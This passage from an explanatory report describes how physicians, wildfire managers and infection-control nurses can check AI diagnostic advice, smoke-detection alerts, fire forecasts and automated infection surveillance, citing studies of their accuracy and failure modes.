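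A hospital could still try a prompt like this, since it interrupts physicians only when they disagree with the system. Liu and Wu warn that physicians might start to ignore it over time. It also doesn't help with errors that the physician and the system share, because physicians who agreed with the AI in the experiment went straight to the next case.

### Whether to train physicians to judge the advice

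The simplest exercise is to ask physicians whether they think the AI is right. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu, 2024) tested this at Dokkyo Medical University in Japan. Twenty physicians read 20 medical histories, with three minutes for each. Every history came with 10 possible diagnoses from an AI system that questions patients on a tablet in the waiting room. The list included the right diagnosis in half of the cases. Ten of the physicians also had to say whether they thought the right diagnosis was on the list.

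The physicians who answered this question diagnosed 41.5% of the cases correctly, compared with 46% for the others. The confidence interval runs from about 13 points worse to 4 points better, so the exercise is unlikely to have had a large benefit. The physicians' answers suggest why:

| | Physician thought the list included the right diagnosis | Physician thought it did not |
|---|---|---|
| **List included it** | 87 | 13 |
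| **List did not include it** | 64 | 36 |

The physicians trusted 87% of the good lists, but also 64% of the bad ones. They had to answer the question without any new information on which to base a judgement.

Physicians made the right diagnosis 54.5% of the time when they judged the list correctly and 20.8% of the time when they misjudged it. Their knowledge may explain both the correct judgements and the correct diagnoses, since a physician who recognises the disease can easily see whether it is on the list. The gap therefore doesn't show that better-calibrated trust would more than double their accuracy.

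Later trials suggest that physicians need more specific help. Qazi and colleagues gave physicians a rating independent of their own judgement, and Liu and Wu gave one group a cue when there was a disagreement to resolve. Sakamoto and colleagues also propose asking physicians where the inconsistencies are, because earlier research found that specific reflection worked better than a general check.

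None of these trials compared trained and untrained physicians, so they don't show how much a course on AI adds. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites work suggesting that language models help more when hospitals combine them with AI training or a collaborative workflow. Physicians' previous experience with AI may matter too. Everett and colleagues used the same cases as the earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, in which ordinary GPT-4 did not significantly help physicians. Everett's team credits its customised system for the better result, but only 8% of its participants had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

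A reasonable but untested way to train physicians would use the hospital's own cases, with right and wrong AI advice in about the proportions they will see at work. Each physician would commit to a diagnosis, see the AI's advice, make a final diagnosis, and then learn the correct one. Afterwards, the hospital could tell each physician how often they had accepted right advice and how often they had accepted wrong advice.

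### A procedure for the bedside

A physician can combine these ideas in five steps, although no trial has tested the whole sequence:

1. Form a view. Before opening the AI output, write down the most likely diagnosis and a rough probability for the most dangerous alternative.
2. Look at the output, including its score, any flag and the facts it cites.
3. Name the disagreement in one sentence, and ask whether it changes what to do next.
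4. Check the one fact that would settle it, starting with anything that takes only a question or a glance at the chart.
5. Decide, and note the reason.

Suppose the emergency physician from the first example writes down pneumonia and puts the chance of a clot at 2%, while the software's estimate is 8%. She orders a scan when the chance is above 5%, so the two estimates lead to different decisions. If her own estimate had been 10%, both would have been above 5%, and she could have ordered the scan without working out which estimate was right.

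The software's explanation lists an operation two weeks ago that the physician had missed in the record, so she asks the patient about it. If the patient confirms it, her estimate rises above 5% and she orders the scan. If the operation was two years ago and someone entered the wrong date, the main reason for the software's score no longer holds, so she corrects the record and checks the new score before deciding.

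Checking the cited facts can expose errors. In Everett and colleagues' trial, a physician noticed that the system's output cited a fever that the case did not mention. The patient's temperature was 99.6°F, below the usual threshold of 100.4°F for a fever.

If no fact can settle the disagreement in time, the physician has to go by whether she or the system has been more accurate on similar local cases and which mistake would do more harm. When she and the system agree, she can skip the third and fourth steps, but she should still ask whether a dangerous alternative remains likely enough to justify a test.

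## How fire managers can check smoke alerts, spread forecasts and strategy maps

Fire agencies use AI systems to find new fires, forecast where fires will start or spread, and map where crews have the best chance of stopping them. A dispatcher may have two minutes to check a smoke alert, while a planning team can spend an evening comparing a forecast with the fire.

### How cameras and satellites find fires

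A smoke-detection camera takes pictures as it turns in a circle. Software scores each picture for signs of smoke, sometimes by comparing it with an earlier one from the same angle, and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. One picture gives the direction of the smoke but not its distance, so locating the smoke usually requires a second camera.

ALERTCalifornia, a network based at the University of California San Diego, has nearly 1,300 cameras and sensor arrays. Its founder, Neal Driscoll, told The Malibu Times that the cameras sweep the horizon about every two minutes, taking 12 frames per sweep, and use near-infrared imaging at night. When the software detects a fire, it compares views from different cameras to verify the location before sending an alert.

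Satellites detect fires mainly by their heat. Software compares each patch of ground with its surroundings and flags unusually hot ones. A patch can be hundreds of metres across, so a small fire may not warm it enough to stand out, and thick cloud can hide even a large fire. Gas flares and sun-baked rock can look like fires. Falconer (2026), in *AI's growing role in wildfire response*, reports that the US Wildland Fire Service sees a use for AI in sorting satellite data. Jason Fallon, head of its intelligence division, said AI can help staff "separate noise from reality".

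Heat readings can also be wrong. Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *AI4Fire*, examined public datasets while building a set of wildfire tests for language models. In each of 67 aerial images of fire, the highest recorded temperature was exactly 187.424°C. Something had cut off the hotter readings, but the researchers could not identify what. Because the dataset's labels used a 200°C threshold, these scenes were labelled as smouldering or free of fire. An analyst who sees the same maximum in image after image should suspect the sensor or the software.

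### What the published detection figures leave out

CAL FIRE, the state fire agency, has access to the ALERTCalifornia camera network and shows its live feeds on incident pages. Driscoll said the cameras often spot fires before the first emergency call, by up to 2.5 hours, but Driscoll's claims don't include a rate of false alerts or missed fires. The same article credits the cameras with helping crews stop two fires near Malibu in August, but two successes aren't enough to tell how the fires would have gone without the cameras.

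Lead times also leave out the fires that cameras never found. Suppose 50 fires start within view of a camera network in one season. The cameras find 40 of them, 30 before the first phone call and 10 after it. An average lead time based on the 30 early detections would look impressive but leave out the 10 late detections and the 10 missed fires. An agency should therefore ask its supplier for results on every known fire within view, including those the cameras missed.

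Zhao and colleagues provide some independent figures, but they tested general-purpose language models rather than dedicated smoke detectors. They gave six models 112 archived camera frames with smoke and 84 without. The models found between 51% and 64% of the smoke frames, and between 55% and 74% when they also received an earlier, clear frame from the same camera. With the earlier frame, each model found at least four more smoke frames and missed none that it had found before, but four of the six also raised more false alarms.

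This test had a flaw that vendors' tests may share. The clear reference frame came 9 to 30 minutes before the frames without smoke, but 44 to 80 minutes before the frames with smoke. Light and cloud change more over a longer gap, so a detector could do well without recognising smoke. A simple program that measured only how much two frames differed was right 73% of the time on 168 of the frames. When the researchers gave both kinds of frame the same gaps, its accuracy fell to 54%, close to chance. The language models still gained a little from the reference frame. A buyer should ask whether the smoke images in a vendor's test differ from the others in time of day, season or camera.

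### Verifying a smoke alert

In an invented example, a network has 1,000 cameras, and each raises one false alert every ten days, or 100 a day in total. If five real fires start that day and each triggers one alert, only 5 of the 105 alerts are true. A dispatcher who dismissed every alert would be right about 95% of them but miss all five fires. Checking each alert for two minutes would take 3.5 hours, which a staffed dispatch centre has time to do.

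The workload is harder to manage when alerts arrive together. If 60 come in during two windy hours, one dispatcher has to work without a break to keep up, just when a real fire would spread fastest. The agency should plan staffing for those hours instead of for the daily average.

A dispatcher can work through the checks in this order and stop as soon as one settles the matter:

1. Look at the live image and the last few frames. Smoke usually rises from a fixed point, while dust follows a vehicle and fog fills a valley.
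2. Turn a second camera towards the same place and see whether the two directions cross.
3. Compare the location with permitted burns, factories and other known sources of smoke or steam.
4. Look for emergency calls, and ask any aircraft or lookout nearby.
5. If the alert is still unexplained, send someone, or keep a camera on the spot and set a time to look again.

The second camera helps most when its line of sight crosses the first camera's at close to a right angle. At a distance of ten miles, an error of one degree moves a line of sight by about 0.17 miles. The estimated location moves by about the same amount if the two lines meet at a right angle, but it can move by about a mile if they meet at only 10 degrees, which is enough to put the smoke on the wrong side of a ridge.

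The agency could also let software discard any alert that a second camera does not confirm. Suppose this removes 90 of the 100 false alerts, along with one real fire that only one camera can see. The share of true alerts rises from 5% to 29%, and checking takes 28 minutes instead of 3.5 hours, but the agency misses one of the five real fires. It would do better to move unconfirmed alerts down the list than to delete them.

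The third and fourth checks, for permitted burns and emergency calls, can mislead. A permitted burn may explain the smoke, but it can also escape, so the dispatcher should call the crew in charge if the smoke is larger than expected or in a slightly different place. A lack of emergency calls is good evidence against a fire beside a busy road at noon, but very weak evidence in an empty canyon at 3 a.m., where a camera is most useful.

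### What danger and spread forecasts predict

A danger forecast estimates where fires are likely to start, usually over a whole region, and managers use it to decide where to station crews. A spread forecast estimates where a fire that is already burning will go. Managers use it to decide whom to evacuate and where to build a fire line, a strip cleared of fuel.

Many agencies rate fire danger with an index calculated from the weather, such as the Canadian Fire Weather Index. These indices are easy to compute. However, they often mark very broad areas as hazardous, according to *Trustworthy Data-Driven Wildfire Risk Prediction and Understanding in Western Canada* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Machine-learning models find patterns in records of past fires, weather, vegetation, terrain and human activity.

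Spread forecasts come from both physics-based simulators and learned models. A typical simulator combines physical reasoning with laboratory measurements. It calculates the speed of the fire's edge as

$$\text{speed} = \frac{\text{heat that reaches the unburned fuel}}{\text{heat needed to ignite that fuel}}$$

Wind and slope increase the top of the fraction, and moisture increases the bottom. The simulator repeats the calculation across a map, step by step. An analyst who sees a strange forecast can check each input for errors, such as a wrong wind speed or an outdated fuel map. A learned spread model may capture effects the equations leave out, but the analyst can inspect less of it, and developers have to train it on enough fires like the current one.

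### Ensembles and burn-probability maps

Nobody knows tomorrow's wind exactly, so analysts run a simulator many times with slightly different weather. This set of runs is an ensemble. Counting how often each place burns produces a burn-probability map:

$$P(x) = \frac{\text{number of runs in which place } x \text{ burns}}{\text{total number of runs}}$$

If the fire reaches a village in 30 of 200 runs, the map shows 15% there. Chance variation between runs could put that figure off by about five percentage points either way. The larger risk is an error that every run shares. If the fuel map shows grass where there is now dense brush, all 200 runs will be wrong in the same way, and running 2,000 would not correct the error.

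The map also doesn't show which places are likely to burn in the same fire. Suppose two villages each have a 15% burn probability. If the same 30 of 200 runs reach both, the chance that at least one burns is 15%. If no run reaches both, perhaps because one village lies east of the fire and the other west, the chance is 30%. A manager with one evacuation team needs to know which case applies and should ask the analyst how many runs reach both villages. The map doesn't show the shape of a likely fire either, because the area above 15% combines parts of many fires.

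### What uncertainty estimates add to a danger forecast

In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025), Kondylatos, Papadopoulos and colleagues compared an ordinary neural network with versions that also estimated their own uncertainty. Their data covered 25,722 fires in the Mediterranean, and they tested the networks on fires from 2021 and 2022. The best of the uncertainty-estimating versions caught 82% of fires one day ahead, compared with 74% for the ordinary network, but it raised six or seven more false alarms for every 100 fires. The expected calibration error also fell from 0.031 to 0.010.

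Managers should not read even the better-calibrated score as the chance of a fire on the ground, because the researchers used one fire for every two cases without a fire. In the full data, only about one square kilometre in two million has a fire on a given day. If the cases without fire were typical, a score of 80% would correspond to a chance of about one in 250,000. The score can still rank places from more to less dangerous.

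Xu and colleagues' figures for western Canada need the same care. They trained a model on fires up to 2020 and tested it on the severe seasons of 2023 and 2024. It caught 88% of fires, and 92% of its fire predictions were right. Together with the false-positive rate of 7.4%, these figures imply that about half of the test cases were fires. At that false-positive rate, a model applied to the whole study area of 2.4 million square kilometres would wrongly predict fire across roughly 177,000 square kilometres every day.

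Results also varied between landscapes. In 2024, the model caught about 99% of fires in savanna but only about 70% in mixed forest, where every competing model caught less than 60%. Xu and colleagues attribute the lower rates in mixed forest partly to layered canopies and to the scattered ignitions that come with nearby human activity. A manager working in mixed forest should ask for results from that landscape.

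Both studies measured epistemic uncertainty, which more data can reduce, separately from aleatoric uncertainty. Xu and colleagues found that epistemic uncertainty stayed low for places without fires but rose for fires that the model missed. False alarms were mainly associated with aleatoric uncertainty. A place with low predicted danger and high epistemic uncertainty is therefore worth checking again. Most such places still won't burn because fires are so rare, so the finding can justify an extra patrol or a camera check but would hardly justify moving a crew.

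Kondylatos and colleagues give two examples. On August 2, 2021, their map of the Greek island of Evia showed high danger and low uncertainty where a fire burned about 50,000 hectares. On July 14, 2022, a fire near Madrid burned 868 hectares. It started where the map showed fairly low danger but high uncertainty. The researchers chose these examples, so they show how to read such a map but don't measure how often it works.

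An agency that uses only the predictions with low uncertainty will ignore a disproportionate number of the places that burn. When Kondylatos and colleagues discarded the most uncertain 20% of predictions, the F1 score, a combined measure of missed fires and false alarms, improved from about 0.79 to 0.86, but fires were more common among the discarded predictions than among the rest. The researchers warn of this problem and recommend combining the forecasts with current conditions or expert systems.

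Forecasts up to ten days ahead were only 8% less accurate than next-day forecasts on the researchers' main measure. A ten-day forecast still isn't necessarily a good guide to a particular afternoon, because the model used only conditions observed before the forecast was made. Even its next-day forecasts had no information about the wind on the day itself, which a manager can estimate from a weather forecast.

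### Testing a spread forecast against the fire

The best test of today's spread forecast is how well the last one did. Once someone has mapped the fire's edge from an aircraft or the ground, an analyst can lay the earlier forecast over it. In this invented example, the forecast covered 24 hours:

| | Whole fire (hectares) | Growth only (hectares) |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 800 | 0 |
| Forecast after 24 hours | 1,200 | 400 |
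| Observed after 24 hours | 1,500 | 700 |
| Both forecast and observed | 1,000 | 200 |
| Share of observed area that the forecast covered | 67% | 29% |

The forecast seems fairly good when the comparison includes the 800 hectares that had already burned, but it identified only 200 of the 700 hectares of new growth. Analysts should therefore compare the predicted growth with the actual growth and note where the errors fell, because underestimating the fire's advance towards a town matters far more than overestimating its advance towards bare rock.

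A fire may be smaller than forecast because crews stopped one side or rain arrived early, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean the forecast was wrong. The analyst should ask what happened on the ground before correcting the inputs. The analyst should also check when each perimeter was mapped, because a map drawn from a morning flight may be several hours old by the afternoon briefing.

An agency has to combine results from many fires to check whether burn probabilities are calibrated. Neighbouring places burn or survive together, so thousands of map cells from a single fire may amount to only a few independent results.

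Before relying on the new forecast, the analyst should compare the wind speed and direction it assumes with the latest readings from nearby stations. If the wind is 30 degrees away from the forecast direction, the front of a fire that runs three kilometres ends up about 1.6 kilometres from where the map put it. If the wind has already changed, the analyst should run the forecast again, or at least mark the side of the fire where the danger has increased.

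### Conditions outside a model's experience

When a fire is unlike those that a model's developers used, the forecast map will usually look the same as on any other day, so someone has to ask about the following conditions:

- The vegetation has changed since the last fuel map, because of a storm, insects, logging or a recent fire.
- Fuel moisture, temperature or wind is beyond the range in the training records or in the simulator's tests.
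- The fire is large enough to create its own wind. In 2024, a fire in Canada's Jasper National Park produced winds of tornado force and destroyed 358 structures.
- It is late in the season. Xu and colleagues found higher uncertainty then, even for places with the same predicted danger.
- Crews, aircraft or deliberate burning are changing the fire's path, and the model has no data on them.

Extreme wildfires are a particular problem because there have been so few of them. Falconer cites a US Government Accountability Office warning that the limited data can hinder forecasts. Some managers told researchers that fire models had underestimated what they saw in recent seasons.

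Models also lack local facts that nobody entered. Fallon's example is a road where the residents have no vehicles and would need help to evacuate. Even with a spread forecast accurate to the minute, a manager who planned for a normal evacuation could leave those people too little time.

### Language models and the next day's staffing

Fire agencies have also begun to test general-purpose language models. In one of their tests, Zhao and colleagues used official reports covering 300 days of past fires and asked the six models how many people would be working on a fire the next day. They compared the answers with the simplest possible rule, which is to repeat today's number.

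None of the models did better than the rule. The measure of error was the gap between the forecast and the actual number, divided by the fire's average staffing. For a fire that averages 200 people, the results translate as follows:

| Method | Average error | For a fire with 200 people |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat today's number | 0.146 | 29 people |
| Language models, from the fire's own record | 0.157 to 0.193 | 31 to 39 people |
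| Language models, with similar past fires added | 0.170 to 0.248 | 34 to 50 people |

Five of the six models became less accurate when given up to six similar fires as examples. Two of the models mostly copied the middle value of the examples, one of them on 284 of the 300 days. A manager can easily miss this copying because a forecast that cites similar fires seems well supported.

The rule is hard to beat because staffing changes slowly from day to day. It also predicts how many people agencies sent, which may differ from how many the fire needed, so matching it would not show that a model gives good staffing advice. The test used plain prompts without worked examples, and other methods might do better. An agency considering a staffing tool should test it separately on the days that matter most, when a fire suddenly grows and yesterday's number is wrong.

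The models' fire-danger estimates were also poorly calibrated, with calibration errors from 0.119 to 0.326, compared with 0.037 for a rule based only on the month. Telling the models how common fires were in the sample improved calibration considerably in most cases. Small changes in the wording of the question changed which model did best. A manager should therefore not treat a chatbot's estimate of the chance of a fire as a forecast.

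Language models were much more useful for looking up records. When they could search a database of 2.3 million US fires, every model answered at least 88% of questions about it correctly, compared with at most 16% without access. The two weaker models made most of their remaining errors by searching for dates in the wrong format. Staff can catch such errors if the software shows the search it ran.

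Falconer describes a more specialised method, being developed by a team at the University of Washington, that predicts how several fires would develop under different levels of firefighting and then recommends where to send crews. The work has not yet been peer reviewed. Fallon thinks such research could help but says, "I don't think we know yet to what degree."

### Maps of suppression difficulty and control locations

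Once a fire is too large to put out quickly, managers have to choose where to stop it. The US Forest Service offers maps for this on the Risk Management Assistance (RMA) dashboard, a free website it developed in 2020. *The Diffusion of Risk Management Assistance for Wildland Fire Management* (Beeton, Aldworth and colleagues, 2025) describes the main ones. The last column of the table below adds checks that a team can make on the day.

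| Map | What it shows | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression Difficulty Index | Where crews can work more safely and easily, based on modelled fire behaviour, terrain, access and how fast they can build a line | Whether today's weather resembles the weather behind the map |
| Potential Control Locations | Where a line is likely to hold, learned from where past fires stopped | Whether the road or ridge is still clear of fuel |
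| Snag hazard | Where many tall dead trees could fall on crews | Whether storms or fires have killed more trees |
| Ground evacuation time | How long it takes to get an injured person to hospital | Whether the roads are open |

Only the control-location map uses machine learning, and one of its inputs is the difficulty index. When the same ridge looks favourable on both maps, the agreement is therefore not independent evidence. The control-location map also depends on where crews chose to try to stop past fires. They have seldom tried in some kinds of terrain, so a low rating there may partly reflect a lack of attempts.

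Both maps assume fixed conditions and do not update with the weather. A place with a poor rating may be a good place to fight the fire if rain or calm air has slowed it, and even a highly rated line may fail on a day more extreme than the map assumes. A manager should find out which conditions the map represents before using it to accept or reject a plan.

### What earns and loses managers' trust

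Beeton and colleagues received 94 usable survey responses about the 2021 season, covering 69 fires. They also interviewed 14 people who had worked on two fires in 2022, in New Mexico and Oregon. Most survey respondents found the tools relevant, accurate and easy to interpret. They used the maps to find places for fire lines, assess risks to crews and explain decisions to the public and to incoming teams.

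Trust grew when people saw that a fire's final edge matched the maps. This is sensible evidence, but it is weaker if crews built their lines where the map recommended, because the fire's edge would then tend to follow the map even if other lines would have held just as well. Lines that crews built against the map's recommendations would be a stronger test.

Managers disagreed about those lines. One said that when the maps leave a large area to the fire, people often rely on local knowledge instead and build a line that the fire burns over or never reaches. Another said that teams had succeeded where the maps suggested they would fail, most often because the weather had changed. Both accounts are plausible, and an agency could test them in its own area by recording each line's rating, the weather and whether the line held.

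Respondents also said that a respected colleague who knew the tools could win over sceptics, and that a sceptical incident commander could stop a whole team from using them. Some teams went back to familiar methods under stress, while others turned to the maps because recent fires were unlike anything they knew.

The survey probably gives a favourable picture. The researchers recruited respondents with help from RMA's leaders and could not calculate a response rate, because nobody knows how many people used the dashboard. They say the results do not represent all fire managers. The accuracy ratings are also opinions, since the survey did not compare the maps with what happened.

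### Evidence of use and evidence of better decisions

US federal policy requires a formal decision support system for long-lasting fires. Fillmore and Paveglio (2023), in *Use of the Wildland Fire Decision Support System (WFDSS)*, interviewed 46 Forest Service employees in the Southwest who had accounts on that system. The employees considered it efficient for sharing information and recording the reasons for decisions, though this does not show that it improved those decisions. They also saw gaps in technical skill and wanted specialist training.

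Managers may also seldom use a tool they have access to. Frisvold, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Information Source and User Attributes Affect Use of Fire Management Information*, analysed a 2021 survey in which 175 managers in the Southwest reported which of 33 information sources they used. The managers were less likely to use decision support tools than general weather websites. Their agency, role and dispatch centre helped predict which sources they used, while age, education and years of experience added very little to the prediction. An agency that wants people to use a tool may therefore have more success changing routines at a dispatch centre than looking for more receptive staff.

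Rapp, Courtney and colleagues (2026), in *Wildfire decision support tools*, reviewed 27 papers on how practitioners use such tools. Poor communication, workplace culture and a lack of staff or skills hindered practitioners, while training, trusted colleagues and ease of use helped them. But they found that researchers had paid comparatively little attention to whether the tools improve decisions. They warn against using managers' reports of greater confidence as evidence that a tool improves decisions, because confidence can rise even when decisions don't improve. More information can also overload people during a fire.

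Outcomes alone are a poor measure of a decision because luck affects them so much. A reckless plan may succeed if the wind drops. Rapp and colleagues therefore favour judging a decision by whether it fits the managers' stated priorities. If a team says crew safety comes first but then, without giving a reason, sends people through the area with the most dead trees, it has made a poor decision even if nobody is hurt. A team can meet this standard by reasoning carefully from an inaccurate map, so an agency has to check the map's accuracy separately.

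Comparing fires where teams used a tool with fires where they did not would also be misleading. In Beeton and colleagues' study, people turned to the maps partly because fires were difficult and crews were short. Those fires would probably have gone worse than average anyway, so the maps could look harmful even if they helped.

An agency could run an exercise to test whether strategy maps help managers, rather than just whether managers like them. It would give teams the same past fire and show the maps to half of them, chosen at random. Each team would state its priorities and choose a plan. Reviewers who did not know which teams had the maps would then judge how well each plan served that team's priorities. Some of the maps should contain errors, to test whether teams notice them.

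### A checklist for an incident briefing

The Forest Service already has a structure for discussing strategy, the Incident Strategic Alignment Process. Buettner, Aldworth and colleagues (2025), in *Innovation to support wildfire risk-based decision-making*, interviewed 30 people who had experience with it on fires in 2023. The interviewees valued its consistent approach and the difficult conversations it prompted. The process covers what is at risk, the strategy, the danger to responders and the chance of success. The checklist below adds questions about alerts and forecasts to those four subjects.

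| Subject | Ask at the briefing | If nobody can answer |
|---|---|---|
| New alerts | Who or what has confirmed each one, apart from the camera that raised it? | Assign someone to check and set a time |
| Last forecast | How much of the fire's growth since the last briefing did it get right? | Compare it with the latest perimeter before using the new one |
| Wind | What wind does the new forecast assume, and what do nearby stations report now? | Treat the forecast direction of spread as unreliable |
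| Unfamiliar conditions | Is anything about the fuel, weather or fire behaviour outside what the model has covered? | Plan for faster spread than the forecast shows |
| What is at risk | What are we protecting, and what do local people know that is not in the data? | Call the local fire station or sheriff |
| Strategy | What weather do the strategy maps assume, and who has seen the proposed line? | Send a scout before committing crews |
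| Danger to responders | Where are the dead trees, the escape routes and the nearest open road to a hospital? | Keep crews out until someone finds out |
| Chance of success | What would show that the plan is failing, and who is watching for it? | Name a lookout and agree on the signal to withdraw |

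## How infection-control nurses can check automated infection surveillance

An infection-control nurse usually has more time than a dispatcher but must follow stricter rules. When she counts hospital-acquired infections for national reporting, she decides whether the chart meets a written definition, not whether the patient was ill or needed antibiotics. Software that interprets the chart as a good physician would can therefore classify a case incorrectly.

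### What counts as an infection

US hospitals report infections to the National Healthcare Safety Network (NHSN), which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs. The clinical definition of an infection differs from the surveillance definition, according to training slides from SPICE (2026), an infection-control programme at the University of North Carolina.

In CDC's *Urinary Tract Infection* (2026), the main definition of a catheter-associated infection has three conditions:

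- The patient had a urinary catheter for more than two consecutive days in an inpatient unit, and it was still in place on the date of the infection or the day before.
- The patient had at least one listed symptom, such as a temperature above 38.0°C.
- A urine culture grew no more than two species, including at least one bacterium at 100,000 colony-forming units per millilitre (CFU/ml) or more. A colony-forming unit is roughly one living bacterium.

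CDC's *Identifying Healthcare-associated Infections (HAI) for NHSN Surveillance* (2026) sets the timing rules. For most infections, every element of the infection's definition has to occur between three days before the first positive test and three days after it. The date of the infection is the day the first of these elements appears. If that is day 3 in hospital or later, the infection counts as hospital-acquired. Suppose a urine culture taken on day 4 is positive. If the patient's fever began on day 2, the infection counts as present on admission. If it began on day 5, the infection is dated day 4 and counts as hospital-acquired.

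Clinical judgement and the surveillance definition can disagree. A physician's diagnosis of a urinary infection does not satisfy the definition, so a patient can be treated for an infection that doesn't count. A fever counts towards the definition even when the physician attributes it to something else.

Checking a bloodstream infection also means deciding whether it counts against a central line, a tube that ends in a large vein. CDC counts it only if the bacteria did not come from an infection elsewhere in the body. The line must also have been in place for more than two days, and still present on the date of the infection or the day before.

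Hospitals have to follow these rules even when a case seems to deserve an exception, because others compare their infection counts. According to *Adherence to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's (CDC's) Infection Definitions*, by CDC and CMS (the federal agency that runs Medicare), insurers use the counts to set incentive payments and patients may use them to choose a hospital. A hospital that over-counts can lose money and send its prevention staff to a unit that has no problem. Under-counting hides infections that staff could have prevented, and deliberate under-reporting may break the law.

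### Where a language model departs from the rules

*Hidden failure modes of large language models in healthcare-associated infection surveillance* (Alzyood, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of GPT-5.1 Thinking on 70 invented cases, 28 of which met an NHSN definition. The researchers gave the model the 2025 definitions and tried three sets of instructions. It classified 78.6% of the cases correctly when asked for a yes or no with a brief reason, 88.6% when asked to list the criteria met and not met, and 95.7% when told to check every rule explicitly.

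Almost all the model's errors were over-counts. With the simplest instructions, it wrongly counted 14 of the 42 cases that did not meet a definition and missed one of the 28 that did.

In one case, a patient with a catheter and symptoms had a urine culture of 80,000 CFU/ml. With the simplest instructions, the model wrongly counted this as a catheter-associated infection. A physician might well have treated this patient, but the surveillance definition requires at least 100,000 CFU/ml.

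In another case, the patient's central line came out three days before bacteria appeared in the blood, too early for the infection to count against the line. The model overlooked the removal date at first. When the researchers asked it to reason in steps, it described the dates correctly but still counted a line infection. It got the case right only when they told it to check every rule. With those instructions, it made no errors about thresholds or dates.

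The model made the third error under all three sets of instructions. The patient had very few white blood cells, severe inflammation of the lining of the mouth and gut, and a gut bacterium, *Enterococcus faecium*, in the blood. NHSN puts bloodstream infections in patients like this in a separate category and excludes them from line infections, because the bacteria may have entered through the damaged lining. The model attributed the infection to the line every time. It did the same for a patient whose scans suggested an infection in the abdomen.

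Better instructions therefore seem to fix errors about numbers and dates more easily than errors about where an infection came from. This pattern is tentative because only three errors remained under the strictest instructions. Nobody has tested those instructions on new cases, and the model answered each case only once per set of instructions. Real charts are also messier than these summaries, so Alzyood and colleagues expect lower accuracy in practice. But 20 of the 70 cases were deliberately difficult, probably a larger share than a nurse would meet in routine work.

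### Why a good clinical explanation is weak evidence

Physicians can often use an AI system's explanation by checking the facts it cites. An infection-control nurse has to be more careful, because the label can be wrong even when the facts are right and the clinical reasoning is sound. "Catheter, fever, bacteria in the urine" is as good an argument for an infection at 80,000 CFU/ml as at 120,000, so it can't help her tell which case meets the surveillance definition. Her clinical training may even make the wrong label more convincing.

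Four checks are more useful than the explanation:

| Check | Question for the nurse | Example of an error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Count | Does every number reach its threshold? | A culture of 80,000 CFU/ml accepted as positive |
| Date | Do all the elements fall within the window, and which came first? | An infection present on admission counted against the hospital |
| Device window | How long was the device in, and when did it come out? | A line infection counted three days after removal |
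| Alternative source | Could the bacteria have come from somewhere else? | An abdominal infection blamed on the line |

The last check, whether the bacteria came from another part of the body, takes the most judgement. CDC accepts another site as the source only if the infection there meets the CDC definition for that type of infection. A physician's remark that the bacteria "probably came from the abdomen" is therefore a reason to check the case against the abdominal definition, but it is not enough to rule out a line infection.

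For urinary infections, CDC's *Documentation Review Checklist* (2026) has a box and a date field for each element. A hospital could have its software fill in this form instead of writing a paragraph, and link each entry to the part of the chart that supports it. The nurse would then check a few entries against their sources.

The nurse at the start of this report opened a record labelled "no infection" and found a fever on the fourth day. Suppose the patient had a catheter from day 1 to day 5, a urine sample collected on day 6 grew 120,000 CFU/ml of one bacterium, and the physician wrote that the fever was probably a reaction to a drug. The window runs from day 3 to day 9, so it includes the fever, and the infection is dated to day 4. By then the catheter had been in place for more than two days. The case therefore counts as an infection whatever caused the fever, and the label is wrong.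 If staff had collected the sample on day 8, the window would have started on day 5 and this fever would not have counted.

### Facts that the software never received

Whoever does these checks needs to have the relevant facts. *Performance of a large language model for identifying central line-associated bloodstream infections* (Rodriguez-Nava, Egoryan and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot at Stanford in which GPT-4 reviewed information from the charts of 40 patients. Infection-control staff had already decided that 20 had line infections and 20 did not. The model identified 16 of the 20 infections (80%) but correctly ruled out infection in only 7 of the other 20 patients (35%).

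The model had seen only the blood culture results and two progress notes for each patient, because it could not take in more text. Of its 17 disagreements with the staff, 11 came from missing information, such as a culture from another part of the body. After the researchers supplied the missing facts, sensitivity rose to 90% and specificity to 75%. These figures are optimistic because the researchers added information only where the model had disagreed with the staff. They did not test whether more information would have made any of its right answers wrong.

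The sample was also very small. With 7 of 20 patients cleared, the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 59%. The paper reports a range of 33.3% to 86.5%, which does not match its own counts.

Even with fuller records, dates are a weak point. In *Leveraging a large language model to support expansion of surveillance activities*, Basnet, Mull and colleagues (2026) studied infections of pacemakers and similar heart devices in the US Veterans Affairs health system. An older algorithm had narrowed 12,927 procedures to 334 with at least a 10% chance of infection, and staff had reviewed those charts by hand. The researchers then gave GPT-4o selected notes from 50 patients with infections and 50 without.

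GPT-4o correctly separated all the infected patients from the uninfected ones. But an infection counts against a procedure only if it begins within 90 days of the procedure and was not already present. When GPT-4o also had to get the timing and attribution right, its sensitivity fell to 82% (95% confidence interval 69% to 91%). Specificity remained 100%, though with 50 patients the true figure could be as low as 93%. The researchers had revised GPT-4o's instructions to correct earlier mistakes with dates, and these results are for the final version, so it might make more errors on a new set of charts.

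A nurse who receives a label from an automated surveillance tool should ask which parts of the chart the tool read. If it did not receive laboratory results or records from another hospital, she has to check those herself.

### When the staff's own answer is wrong

All these studies treat the decisions of infection-control staff as the right answers, although staff also make mistakes. In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Nordman, Najjuuko and colleagues (2026) examined 919 possible catheter-associated urinary infections at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis, of which staff had confirmed 291. In their preferred system, ordinary software reads the culture results, catheter dates and temperatures, while GPT-4o looks for symptoms in the notes. The system then applies fixed rules to determine whether the case counts as a catheter-associated infection.

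| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Rules with fever as the only symptom | 77.7% | 97.1% |
| GPT-4o makes the decision | 88.7% | 86.3% |
| Rules decide, GPT-4o reads whole notes | 88.7% | 86.5% |
| Rules decide, GPT-4o reads selected excerpts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

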